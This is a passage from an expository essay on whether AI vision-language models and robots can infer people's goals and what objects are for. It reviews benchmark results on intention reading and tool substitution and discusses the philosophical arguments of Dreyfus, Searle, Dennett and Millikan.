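The models had no trouble with the word "largest". When Zhang and colleagues removed the partition and retested seven of them, all seven got all 12 scenes right. People make the same kind of mistake less often. In an earlier experiment with real objects, adults reached for the hidden one 24 per cent of the time, and children of about six did so 52 per cent.

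Several models improved greatly when the prompt made them first work out what the director could see. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each went from 0 to 10 correct answers out of 12, and Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12. GPT-5.4 still got none right. Across the nine models, accuracy rose from 12 to 59 per cent.

*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up by some of the same researchers, found the opposite effect. Asking what the director could see made six GPT models choose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points. Without that question, five of the six chose it in at most 7 per cent of their replies. One of the five, GPT-5.5, had chosen it in 10 of the 12 scenes in August. The August models answered without reasoning first, while the October models could reason before they replied, which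 may explain much of the difference.

The follow-up also suggests why the extra question led to more errors. The models still mostly reported correctly what the director could see, but they became more likely to take "the largest block" to mean the largest one in their own view. When the prompt explained that the director didn't know about the hidden block and was referring only to visible ones, fewer than 1 per cent of replies described the director's view correctly but chose the wrong block. The newer GPT-6 Astra hardly needed the explanation, choosing the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even when asked the extra question.

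The 12 per cent from August therefore measures how particular models responded to a particular prompt, and is weak evidence of what vision-language models can do in general. These models may still be weak at acting on what somebody else is doing. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) had models control two simulated characters who could speak, move, look at things and change their expressions. Most of the vision-language models couldn't make a character's movements and glances point consistently in one direction. Even when one character did give signals, the other failed to interpret them and respond.

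### Everyday videos and a word game

Scores can be much higher on videos of ordinary life. Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLM*, trained a fairly small vision-language model on a collection of questions about people's intentions in short videos. For example, the correct answer to why a man is pointing at a screen is that he wants to guide a child's attention. Each question has five possible answers, and the trained model chose correctly on 85 per cent of new questions from the same collection, compared with 78 per cent for people.

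But a GPT model that saw the questions and answer options without the videos had already scored 52 per cent, when guessing would give 20. Many of the wrong options must have been implausible whatever the video showed. IntentVLM was trained on the same collection, so it may also have learned which answers the question writers tended to regard as correct. That would help explain how it beat people at judging human intentions.

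When Rahimi and colleagues removed the five answer options, the models' replies shared few words with the official answers. The researchers suggest that the options narrow the problem and let a model take shortcuts. But some of the low-scoring replies may have been right, because counting shared words penalises a model that says "make a hot drink" when the official answer is "prepare some tea".

Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, had language models play a six-player text game, which requires no vision. Five players receive the same secret word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple". Nobody is told who the spy is. The players take turns describing their words without lying, then vote to eliminate a suspect. The spy wins by surviving until only two players remain.

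Spies won 9.6 per cent of games when they just reasoned from the descriptions, 13.8 per cent when they first tried to work out who the other players were, and 17.1 per cent with help from a program that checked their logic. Considering the other players' hidden roles seems to have helped, though all four language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. If everyone had voted at random, the spy would have won at least a third of the games, so the other players must often have noticed the odd descriptions.

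The game is only loosely related to reading goals from actions. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that an "intention" in their study means only which of two similar words best fits what a player says.

### Newer models and ordinary scenes

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test of 25 models, including some released since Zhang and colleagues' study. The models had to answer questions about real photographs and videos in their own words. One question is why a person stops running after a bus. Others concern physical events, hidden objects and patterns, so the overall score covers much more than goals.

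People answered 93 per cent of the 522 questions correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 54 per cent. On the social questions, which include those about intentions and beliefs, it scored 46 per cent, while people scored 89. Social questions were the hardest category for 21 of the 25 models. The human scores are high partly because the researchers discarded any question on which their reviewers disagreed, and kept only 15 per cent of the questions they started with.

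Guessing helped much less when there were no answer options to choose from. GPT-6 Astra scored only 7 per cent when it couldn't see the pictures. By contrast, *BabyVision* (2026) cites a study in which models scored 43 per cent without the pictures on a well-known set of college-level image questions.

In 39 per cent of its errors on questions about people's minds, the model had missed a decisive visual clue, and in 22 per cent it had misidentified a person, an object or somebody's role. It had misread the intention itself in only 23 per cent. GPT-6 Astra gained 18 percentage points on the video questions when it could see up to 500 frames instead of 10, so the 16 frames in the triangle test seem rather few.

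### A missing ability or a poor view

A model might do well on everyday videos and badly on triangles because everyday scenes provide a strong prior. A woman filling a kettle, for example, probably wants a hot drink. The triangles provide almost no prior, so nearly all the evidence is in how and when they move. A model that knew a lot about kitchens but followed movement poorly would produce this pattern of scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results at identifying goals in the PHASE animations fit the same explanation.

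Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that models make little use of movement even in the triangle test. When they showed four models the frames of each clip in reverse order, the average intention score for the coaxing and mocking clips fell only from 2.65 to 2.56. When the models saw only one frame from the middle of each clip, the score was still 1.96. The models may have been responding largely to how the triangles were arranged, or to familiar patterns such as one shape staying close to another. People's stories about Heider and Simmel's film changed much more when it was played backwards.

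A model can also score low because of how it answers. Zhang and colleagues asked only what happened in the animation, so a model could have recognised that one triangle was coaxing the other and still described only their movements. Asking directly what the large triangle wanted would test this.

Showing people the same 16 still frames would also help. If their scores fell to the models' level, the format would explain the models' low scores. Researchers could then give a model the full video, or a written list of the triangles' positions, to see whether it did better. If it could say which triangle moved first and which one followed, but still missed the coaxing in every format, it would probably be unable to infer that kind of aim. Neither of the October studies gave newer models the triangles or Woodward's task, so this question remains open for GPT-6 Astra.

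High scores also need checking, and a good way to do this is to change one detail that affects the goal and keep everything else the same, as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark does when it moves a barrier. The model's answer should then change, but it probably won't if the model relies on the setting or the wording of the options instead of working out the goal from the action.

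## How machines work out what an object is for

The best vision-language models can usually pick the standard tool for a job. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhysToolBench*, showed 32 models pictures of numbered objects and asked which ones would do a given task. When the answer was as obvious as a kitchen knife for cutting vegetables, OpenAI's o3 was right 93 per cent of the time, and five people scored between 92 and 96 per cent. A robot that has to cut the vegetables must also find the edge and the handle, hold the knife properly, and perhaps manage with something else if there is no knife.

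### From an object to its use

Robots can get this knowledge in three main ways: by predicting affordances, by drawing on a language model, or by learning from people's demonstrations.

An affordance predictor uses an object's image or shape to predict which actions the object allows and, often, where to touch it. MAGIC, one of the comparison methods in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), starts with a known way of handling one object and searches images of other objects for points with a similar appearance and curvature. A robot that can lift a mug by its handle might find the handle of a jug this way.

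A robot can also learn what an object affords by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. *DORA* (2025) tested whether a robot hand does better when it is also given information about affordances. With one learning method, this information raised the success rate from 55 to 73 per cent on one task and from 38 to 66 per cent on another, but made almost no difference on a third.

Models often miss some of an object's affordances. In *PAC Bench* (2025), Llama 4 Scout, one of the better vision-language models, named at least one correct affordance about 41 per cent of the time on average, and hardly any model named all of them. Even a complete list would not show what an object is for, just as knowing everything a person could do with Gibson's stone doesn't show that the stone is for any of those things.

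A language model takes a task described in words, often with a picture, and outputs a choice of object or a plan. It has learned a lot about what objects are for from what people write about the things they use. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system called SayCan that combines this knowledge with a check on what is possible. A language model ranks the robot's skills by relevance to an instruction, and a second program estimates which would work in the robot's present situation. If someone spills a drink, for example, the language model might rank fetching a sponge highly, but the second program would give that a low score if the sponge was out of reach. SayCan can only choose among skills the robot already has.

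*VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to design new tools. The model proposes a tool for a job a robot can't do unaided, along with the movements for using it. The system then tries variations of both in simulation and keeps improving the ones that work.

A system that learns from demonstrations turns recordings of people into rules for a robot's actions. In 2019 Gordon Cheng, a roboticist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and his colleagues proposed a version called purposive learning. According to TUM's *Purposive Learning*, the method first estimates what activity a person intends, then generates the rules.

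In the TUM interview *Having a purpose is extremely powerful*, Cheng distinguishes between copying how a person moves, copying what she does, and understanding why she does it. A robot that copies someone's arm movements at the sink will probably break a plate, because its body is different. A robot with a carefully programmed routine for washing that plate will fail when it gets a cup. But a robot that knows what dishes are and what "clean" means can adapt to both.

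Cheng's approach stores such knowledge in an ontology, a network of relations between objects and actions. The network might link a sponge to soaking and rubbing, but not to cutting sausages. His laboratory collected data for it by having many people wash virtual dishes. An earlier system, described in *Understanding the intention of human activities through semantic perception* (2015), ran on a humanoid robot called iCub. It recognised human activities in 0.12 seconds with 85 per cent accuracy.

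More recently, a system called MimicFunc has let robots learn to handle tools from videos of people. One video shows only one use, though, so a robot can't tell from it whether people normally use the object that way, whereas two-year-olds seem to assume people do.

### Holding a knife for the job

The right way for a robot to hold a knife depends on its goal, so recognising the knife isn't enough. If the robot is going to cut with the knife, it should grip the handle. If it is going to give the knife to someone, it should leave the handle free and keep the edge away from the person's hand.

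Valerio Ortenzi and colleagues made this point in a 2019 article about how researchers judge robotic grasping. *Why robots need to understand motive like humans do* (Lockwood, 2019) reports Ortenzi's example of a robot passing a screwdriver to a colleague. By the conventions of the time, the handle was the best place to grip it, so a robot that did so would have counted as successful, even though it could thrust the blade at the person. In another example, a robot's secure grip on a parcel would also have counted as a success, even though it covers the barcode and the firm can't track the delivery.

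Some newer tests use stricter measures. *DORA* separately records whether the robot hand grasps an object, lifts it and turns it into position, as it must with a hammer. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, distinguishes making useful contact from finishing the job. When a robot unscrews a bottle, turning the cap counts as useful contact, but the robot succeeds only if it frees the cap completely and lifts it off under control. Because both tests tell the robot what to achieve, it could pass them without being able to work out from a colleague's outstretched hand that it should give them the screwdriver instead of using it.

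Even when its goal is known, a robot may be reliable only in tidy surroundings. *Acting in Meters* (2026) compares robot models in clean scenes and in scenes with random variations. One model hit a block with a hammer 98 per cent of the time in clean scenes but only 29 per cent of the time in varied ones. The paper's own method raised the lower figure to 42 per cent. The same model rang a bell almost every time in both settings. Hanging up a mug was difficult in both, with success rates of 20 and 40 per cent.

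These figures measure how reliably a robot carries out a use that somebody has already chosen. They don't show whether the robot could work out what an unfamiliar object is for. The tidying robot that Zandonati and colleagues trained had to apply what it had learned to new scenes, but it was learning where people wanted things to go, not what the things were for.

### Making do with whatever is there

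Researchers can test whether a model understands objects beyond their usual functions by taking away the obvious tool. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) did this with children, adults and language models. One task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. Children chose the useful object 85 per cent of the time, adults 96 per cent and GPT-4 76 per cent.

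*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) made the choice harder by adding a second object that people associate with the missing tool. For instance, the correct replacement for a hammer was a saucepan rather than a screwdriver or a saw. Another version had nine options instead of four.

The hardest questions in Zhang and colleagues' *PhysToolBench* show a picture with no standard tool for the job. For example, there may be a flat-head screw to tighten and a coin, but no screwdriver. *Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick ordinary tools out of cluttered scenes. Each picture contains about nine tools on average, and the model must choose the three or so that the job needs and put them in a workable order.

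*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses written descriptions of household objects and their parts. A model must name the object and the part that would work best for a given task, such as the sharp tip of a key for opening a sealed box.

| Test | Best model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gjerde and colleagues, four options | GPT-4o, 86% | 88% |
| Gjerde and colleagues, nine options | GPT-4o, 71% | 79% |
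| Zhang and colleagues, improvised tools in pictures | o3, 50% | 82–89% |
| Ma and colleagues, all the right tools in order | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21% | 38% |
| Qian and colleagues, right object and part | Qwen3-32B, 26% | 15% |

GPT-4o matched people on the four-option task when the prompt told it to assess each object before choosing. The nine-option test did not include that instruction, which may explain part of the gap. Replacing text with pictures made little difference to GPT-4o's score, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 75 to 47 per cent on the four-option task.

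People outperformed models by the widest margin in *PhysToolBench*, but only five people took part and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Ma and colleagues' human figure comes from an annotator who often didn't know the trade in question, but scored 75 per cent on very familiar jobs. The best model may also have had an advantage in their test, because the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the answer key.

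Ma and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lack practical knowledge of what tools do, because in 42 to 61 per cent of errors the model chose a similar tool instead of the right one. But when asked to list every tool in a picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 56 per cent of them, fewer than a specialised object detector. A model can't choose a tool it hasn't detected, so poor vision probably caused some of the failures too.

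*CreativityBench* doesn't show a human lead over machines. Ten people tried 100 of its tasks and chose the right object 45 per cent of the time, but the right part only 15 per cent. Qian and colleagues attribute these low scores to the effort of keeping track of so many written details. The answer key is also debatable. GPT-5.2 generated the descriptions and tasks, and human reviewers rated the official answers 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average. A low score may sometimes reflect a reasonable disagreement about which object is best.

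*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of the test with pictures, in which a model can inspect each object and part before answering. The best score by a model not trained for the task was 24 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 19. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model on examples of careful inspection, along with plausible but wrong reasoning to avoid. Its score rose from 16 to 42 per cent on objects it had not seen in training. Much of the ability therefore seems learnable, but the training tasks came from the same source as the test, so the model may also have learned which kinds of answer tend to be correct in tasks from that source.

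### Fixed uses and impossible ones

Some older models behaved much as if they had functional fixedness. Gjerde and colleagues asked models to choose something to carry water in when there was no glass, and the best option was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 chose it only 10 per cent of the time, and its explanation for rejecting it was that swimming caps keep water out instead of holding it in. It never chose a wig for sweeping the floor, on the grounds that a wig isn't a cleaning tool. GPT-4o chose both every time.

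Models can miss a use for reasons other than fixedness. Both GPT models usually rejected a ruler as too blunt to cut a cucumber into cubes, though 80 per cent of people chose it. Sharpness was the right property to consider, but the models overestimated how sharp a tool must be to cut a cucumber. In *CreativityBench*, models also did worse on rare uses than on common ones, which could be due to fixedness or to having less training data about the rare ones.

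Unlike the experiments on people, none of these tests compares answers given with and without a reminder of an object's usual use. Newly invented tools like Defeyter and German's sticks would suit such a comparison better than Duncker's candle problem, because a model has probably read the solution to the candle problem. Half the prompts would explain what each stick was for. If the explanation made a model less likely to choose the right stick for a different job, the model would show the same effect as the seven-year-olds.

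There is much clearer evidence that models propose uses that are physically impossible. Qian and colleagues had another language model classify a sample of the wrong answers in *CreativityBench*. The most common problem was that the chosen object couldn't do the job, because its shape or material was unsuitable or because the model had imagined a feature the object didn't have. In the version with pictures, one task was to trim wrapping paper without a ruler. An untrained Qwen model chose the rubber grip of a pen, which might stop the paper slipping but has no long straight edge. After training, it chose the flat lid of a storage box.

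Models also accept broken tools. *PhysToolBench* includes questions where the only suitable tool is damaged, such as a cracked plunger, and the model can answer "None". GPT-5 got 37 per cent of these right, while people got 90 to 94 per cent. One small model scored 56 per cent, but only because it tended to answer "None" to everything. On most philosophical accounts, a cracked plunger is still for unblocking drains, so a model that picks it may have identified its function correctly without detecting that it no longer works.

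Models can also make the opposite mistake and overlook uses. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (2026) tested models on what robots with various bodies could do with different objects, and found that the models were more likely to leave out a use than to give a wrong one. The format may matter, because a model can easily leave something off a list, while a question about a job prompts it to choose a tool.

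High scores on creativity tests don't establish that a model can work out what an object is for. For example, *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) instructed models that their ideas "don't have to be practical or realistic". The newest model in the tests of substitute tools is GPT-5.4, so those tests don't show how often later models such as GPT-6 Astra suggest something that wouldn't work.

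### What the maker meant and what people do now

No published study appears to have tested whether AI models weigh a maker's intention against present use as people do. Researchers could adapt Joo and colleagues' experiment, in which a town turns drinking straws into wind chimes. They would invent new objects, so that none could appear in a model's training data, and write a short story about each. The stories would vary in how many people had adopted the new use and how well the object worked for it.

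They could also vary whether the makers had changed the object to suit its new use. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that this matters. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it, and its makers added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers have not developed it for that, so the paper says it hasn't become a lubricant in the way Play-Doh became a toy.

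In some trials the model would rate what the object was for, and in others what explained its shape and existence. New human participants would rate the same stories. A model that weighs the original and present uses as people do should slightly favour the present use in the first kind of trial and strongly favour the original use in the second. If it favoured the original use in both, it would be applying the design stance more strictly than people do. A model might also repeat whichever use the story mentioned last, so half the stories should describe the present use first.

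Ratings alone wouldn't show whether the model acts on its judgement. The researchers could also ask where a robot should put the tubes when it tidies up. If everybody used the tubes as wind chimes but the robot put them in the cutlery drawer, it would be giving too much weight to the maker's intention.

### Giving a robot its purposes

Designers can give a robot an explicit representation of people's purposes instead of leaving it to infer them. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues propose this in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) for robots that learn by exploring without a set task. Such a robot may be rewarded for finding something new or improving a skill, so it can spend its time on things that are no use to anyone or do something intrusive, such as searching somebody's bag.

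In this framework, a purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot's internal version of it, called a desire, doesn't specify a place or a kind of fruit. In each setting, the robot has to find goals that satisfy the desire. These might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. Designers build in some desires, such as keeping the battery charged, and the robot acquires others, called missions, from its users.

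The robot's desire may not match what the user wanted, or the robot may not find suitable goals in a new place. It also has to choose between conflicting desires, for instance if its battery runs low while it is sorting fruit.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues built a version of this with three language-model stages. The first discusses a request with the user until she confirms that it has understood her. The next divides the purpose into missions and gives each a weight. The last writes a formula for each mission, called a drive, that measures how far the robot is from completing it. For moving a red apple to the right-hand side of a table, the drive was:

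drive = max(0, 0.5 − x)

Here x is the apple's position from left to right. If x is 0.2, the drive is 0.3, and it falls to zero once the apple reaches 0.5. The robot learns actions that reduce its drives. Writing the purpose as a formula lets people check it. They could notice, for example, that this one would also give zero if the apple rolled off the right-hand edge of the table.

The researchers tested the system with 45 vague requests for three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets and stacking cylinders by size. They measured how similar each request was in meaning to an ideal description, on a scale where 1 means identical. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and discussion with the user raised the scores to consistently high levels on all three tasks. A picture of the desired result reduced the average discussion from 4.5 rounds to three. Similarity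 is a rough measure, though, because a description that confused left and right could still score highly.

An expert also checked the missions and drives by hand. Discussion with the user produced more valid missions, but for stacking cylinders, the drives were invalid in six of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute the invalid drives to details that were still unclear after the discussion. When they ran an ambiguous description several times, the system often produced different formulas. They suggest asking the user another question when this happens.

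Finally, they gave a robot the purpose of putting a red cylinder in a box and pressing a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the fewest possible and fewer than when it relied on novelty alone.

The drives therefore guided the robot well on this task, but people had already done much of the work of turning purposes into goals. For example, the ideal description for the apples says which apple to move first and where to put each one. The main reason for separating desires from goals is to help a robot find the right goals in a new setting, but the experiments didn't test whether a robot that had learned to sort fruit in one kitchen could do this in another.

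## Whether a machine that gives the right answers grasps purpose

A current vision-language model shown a mug and asked what it is for will almost certainly answer that it is for drinking. Whether the model grasps the mug's purpose depends partly on what "grasp" means. It could mean answering correctly about enough objects to rule out luck. It could also mean representing why the answer is correct, for instance that potters make mugs because people want something to hold hot drinks. Or it could mean caring about the purpose, as someone does when she wants tea and finds her mug cracked.

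People can know what a thing is for without understanding why anyone needed it, and they can understand the need without caring whether it was met. A museum guide may have memorised what every old dental instrument in a case was for without knowing why dentists needed it. A historian who does know may not care whether the patients kept their teeth. Philosophers have given several reasons for thinking that machines can't grasp purpose even in principle, but showing that machines don't care about mugs may not show that they can't recognise one.

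### Heidegger's hammer

One of the oldest arguments comes from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who took its main idea from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger explains a hammer by tracing its purposes. People hammer to fasten things, fasten things to keep out bad weather, and keep out bad weather to give somebody shelter. The series stops there because a person, a being whose own existence matters to it, isn't for anything further.

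A hammer makes sense only alongside nails, boards and the rest of the workshop. Heidegger thinks people understand a hammer best while they are hammering without thinking about it, and that nobody could discover it as equipment just by staring at its shape. Dreyfus gives the example of a blind man who, while using his cane, notices the things he touches with it rather than the pressure in his palm.

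Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), turned this into an argument about computers. It goes roughly as follows:

1. What a thing is for depends on other things and activities, and in the end on people's needs.
2. Almost any fact could turn out to matter when someone deals with a thing. People notice the facts that do matter because they have bodies, needs and something at stake.
3. A computer has no body, needs or stake. It has only stored facts and rules for using them.
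4. A computer therefore can't grasp what things are for.

Dreyfus supports the second premise with an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A bettor who learns that a jockey's mother died yesterday sees at once that the jockey may ride badly. A programmer could store the fact that people often do less than their best after a death in the family, but nobody would think to file it under horse racing. If the computer instead checked everything it knew about jockeys, men and horses, it would never finish.

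One remedy is to store each object's function with the other facts about it. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, thought a few million such facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, replies that "a hammer has the function of hammering" is just another fact, and that it leaves out the nails, the point of building things and the skill of the person hammering. Minsky also suggested grouping facts by typical situations, such as a birthday party, but the program would then need another group of facts to recognise which situation it was in.

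### Networks without rules

This was a strong objection to the programs of 1972, but with today's models, no programmer writes down which facts matter when. Training instead adjusts the numbers in a network until its outputs improve. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, quote an early description of such networks, in which information is "evoked" rather than "found".

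*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) defends a Heideggerian view of AI but grants that networks can now pick out what is relevant without an endless series of rules. They use a mechanism called attention, which scores how relevant each word is to the others and gives higher-scoring words more weight. A language model that has read about the jockey's mother can therefore connect her death with the race, even if nobody has labelled it as relevant to racing.

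Some of Dreyfus's predictions were also wrong. He thought that recognising speech depended on a kind of anticipation that only a creature with a body could have, and that further progress towards machines that take dictation was unlikely, but phones now do this. Language models have also come close to matching people at choosing a substitute for a missing tool, which depends on identifying which of an object's many properties matter. Dreyfus's argument fails if grasping a purpose means answering correctly.

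His point about skill is more convincing. *Should We Fear Large Language Models?* (2024) notes that definitions leave out the feel of a hammer and the movements of the person using it. But people describe things with their uses in mind, so language still captures much of how tools relate to tasks. A model could learn from text that hammers go with nails and that roofs keep out rain without learning how to swing a hammer.

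Researchers have since connected such models to robots' cameras and arms. *Transforming Agency* (2024) argues that this brings the models much closer to theories on which the mind depends on the body, which sceptics about AI have traditionally favoured. The robots are often clumsy, but that isn't an inherent limit. Dreyfus himself saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, provided its parts were sufficiently like a human's.

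The part of the argument about having a stake holds up best. By 2007 Dreyfus took seriously a computer model of the brain that learns from success and failure without stored facts or rules, but he thought even this would need a detailed model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and culture, before things could matter to it as they do to us. Shakeri similarly says that attention calculates relevance without caring about it. On this view, a model can assign a 60 per cent probability to one interpretation and 40 per cent to another, but it can't recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of probabilities.

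Shakeri offers this as an interpretation of the mathematics, not an experimental result. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) makes a bolder claim, that models state falsehoods because they imitate the relations found in language but have no existence of their own to ground those relations. This can't fully explain confident falsehoods, because people have a stake in the world and also say false things with confidence.

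Knowing what a thing is for probably doesn't require having a use for it. Dreyfus says that a Martian who shared no human purposes would be as lost on Earth as a computer. That may be true of a Martian who had to work everything out alone, but a woman who has never wanted to smoke knows what an ashtray is for. Dreyfus could answer that she has wanted other things, so she can imagine wanting a cigarette. A language model has no such experience, but it has a vast amount of writing by people who did want things, and it could learn from this what they needed without needing anything itself. Human needs explain why ashtrays exist, but that doesn't mean that anything that recognises an ashtray must have those needs.

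### Searle's screwdriver

*The Construction of Social Reality* (Searle, 1995) distinguishes features an object has by itself from features that depend on observers. A screwdriver has its weight and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it to be one, use it as one or regard it as one. In Searle's view, God, looking at the world from outside, would see no screwdrivers, only people treating certain objects as screwdrivers.

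Searle argues that the heart's function depends on what people value. Biologists can discover that the heart pumps blood and that this keeps an animal alive, but they call pumping its function because they value survival. If people thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

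Searle holds that functions exist only because conscious beings assign them. He uses this account to explain money and marriage, but it also suggests that a machine without a mind can't assign functions. It can at most repeat the assignments people have made, which isn't the same as grasping them.

Millikan would reject the first premise, since she thinks that a heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did. Searle objects that colds would then have the function of spreading germs, because they spread germs and wouldn't exist otherwise. He adds that the heart would still be for pumping blood even if the theory of evolution turned out to be false. Millikan answers objections of this second kind by saying that she isn't describing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". She compares her definition to a chemist's definition of water, which describes what water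 is even though most people who have talked about water knew nothing of its chemistry. This is a fair answer to the point about evolution, but saying that colds have a function is still just as odd.

The argument about machines fails even if Searle is right about functions. He says it is an "objectively ascertainable fact" that the object in front of him is a screwdriver. Anyone who calls it a chisel is wrong, and a machine can be right or wrong about it too. A medical student who sees a trocar for the first time doesn't assign it a function. She has to learn the one that surgeons and instrument makers assigned it long ago. If she can grasp a function that other people assigned, the fact that people assigned it can't be what prevents a machine from grasping it.

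Critics have also questioned Searle's account. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* accepts that designers deliberately shape a screwdriver and that users intend what it does to a screw, but says that Searle's further claim about observers "seems to be either false or trivial". In *Screwdriver Philosophy*, Kroes (2003) points out that people sometimes use a coin to turn a screw. Searle agrees that a coin isn't a screwdriver, but Kroes argues that he never adequately explains why not. To tell the two apart, a student or a machine would need to know more than what an object can do and what somebody once did with it, and either could learn the rest from other people.

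John Preston explains Searle's more radical argument that computation manipulates symbols according to their form, and that something counts as a symbol only if an observer treats it as one. On this view, nothing about a machine's physics makes it a computer, and computation can never be enough to give its states meaning. If this is right, a model contains no representation of why mugs are for drinking, only electrical activity that engineers describe that way. But that activity causes the model's answers whatever anyone calls it, so researchers can test whether some part of it varies with the purposes of makers and users, and whether changing that part changes the answers. Searle could accept a positive result and still deny that the activity really means anything, in which case he and the researchers would disagree about what meaning is.

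### A vending machine in Panama

People build machines to serve their own purposes, so a machine's purposes seem to be borrowed. One could argue that the machine therefore has no purposes of its own, and so can't understand anybody else's. Philosophers usually discuss whether a machine has its own purposes as a question about meaning. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, reports that Searle and the philosopher Jerry Fodor both think a machine's internal states mean something only because of what people intend, whereas human thoughts have a meaning of their own.

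Dennett starts from a case on which the two sides agree. A vending machine in the United States accepts quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as a quarter. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa would be a mistake. If a soft-drink company in Panama has chosen the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter is now the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

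Dennett then imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry her, asleep, until the year 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps form alliances with rival robots. Because she can't wake up to guide it, it must make its own plans, some of which may be against her interests. His opponents say the robot doesn't really plan anything, because all its purposes come from hers. Dennett replies that natural selection built people, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase, as "survival machines" for their genes, so if the robot's purposes are unreal because of what it was built for, human purposes are unreal too.

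Dennett's claim that people derive their purposes from genes or natural selection is strange, since he admits that genes can't think and that natural selection has no foresight. An opponent could reply that genes and natural selection had no purposes to pass on, and that purposes of one's own began with creatures like us. This reply seems reasonable. Dennett's argument is better at showing that something with a history of design can have real purposes than at showing that a vending machine has any.

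Millikan similarly concludes, by a different argument, that a borrowed purpose is a real one. On her account, organs, habits, tools and conscious intentions all get their purposes from their history. A thing can also get its purpose from whatever produced it, as the first zipper did. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* uses the example of a chameleon, whose skin has a mechanism for hiding it from predators. If the chameleon sits on an oddly patterned cushion, its skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern is still for hiding the chameleon, because that is what the mechanism is for.

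*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) accepts that intentions, and the brain mechanisms behind them, may have functions in Millikan's sense, which depend on history, but denies that these functions are the only thing that makes intentions purposeful. A man pumping water to fill a cistern has that aim now, regardless of what his ancestors' brains did.

Others deny that a machine's purposes have to be borrowed. Nanay (2006) calls this the standard reply and says it has become more promising as AI systems have acquired impressive abilities that nobody built in. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that an artefact could acquire meanings of its own by learning, though it would not have them when first made. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when the machine is learning what a state means and the period when it can get things wrong. The same difficulty would arise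 for a neural network, because its training could stop at almost any point. A trained network has a better claim to its own purposes than a vending machine does, but the claim is still open to dispute, partly because engineers choose what the training rewards.

### Recognising a purpose without having one

A newly hatched cuckoo looks round the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. Getting rid of them leaves it with no rivals for its adoptive parents' attention, but Dennett says the chick surely has no idea of that. So behaviour can have a purpose without any grasp of that purpose.

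A machine doesn't seem to need wants of its own to grasp purpose. The Bayesian model that largely solved the Baby Intuitions Benchmark worked out which objects the agents preferred, but nobody would say it wanted the objects itself. Because it used inverse planning, it also represented, in a limited way, why its answers were correct.

A defender of the argument could say that the researchers did the real grasping when they built the idea of a preference into the model. That would explain where the model got the idea, but people also get many of their ideas from teachers. The defender could also say that the model doesn't know what it is like to want something, which is presumably true and a good reason to deny that it cares about purposes. But whether a machine's purposes come from people has little bearing on what else it might grasp. Caring about a purpose is also different from doing what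 it requires, since a machine might reliably serve someone's purpose without caring about it, or recognise the purpose and do nothing.

### Hammers, nails and word statistics

A more modest argument relies on the fact that language models learn which words are likely to follow others, rather than on claims about bodies, minds or borrowed purposes. People write about hammers and nails together far more often than about hammers and soup, so a model could learn to say that hammers are for driving nails without representing anybody who makes or uses them. If so, its correct answers aren't evidence that it represents why they are correct. The argument doesn't rule out such a representation, but it means researchers have to look for one.

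A machine that relies on word statistics may also have a model of people's purposes. The statistics come from people writing about the things they use, and a network might predict their sentences better if it kept track of who wants what. People rely on associations too, and most have probably never thought about why potters make mugs.

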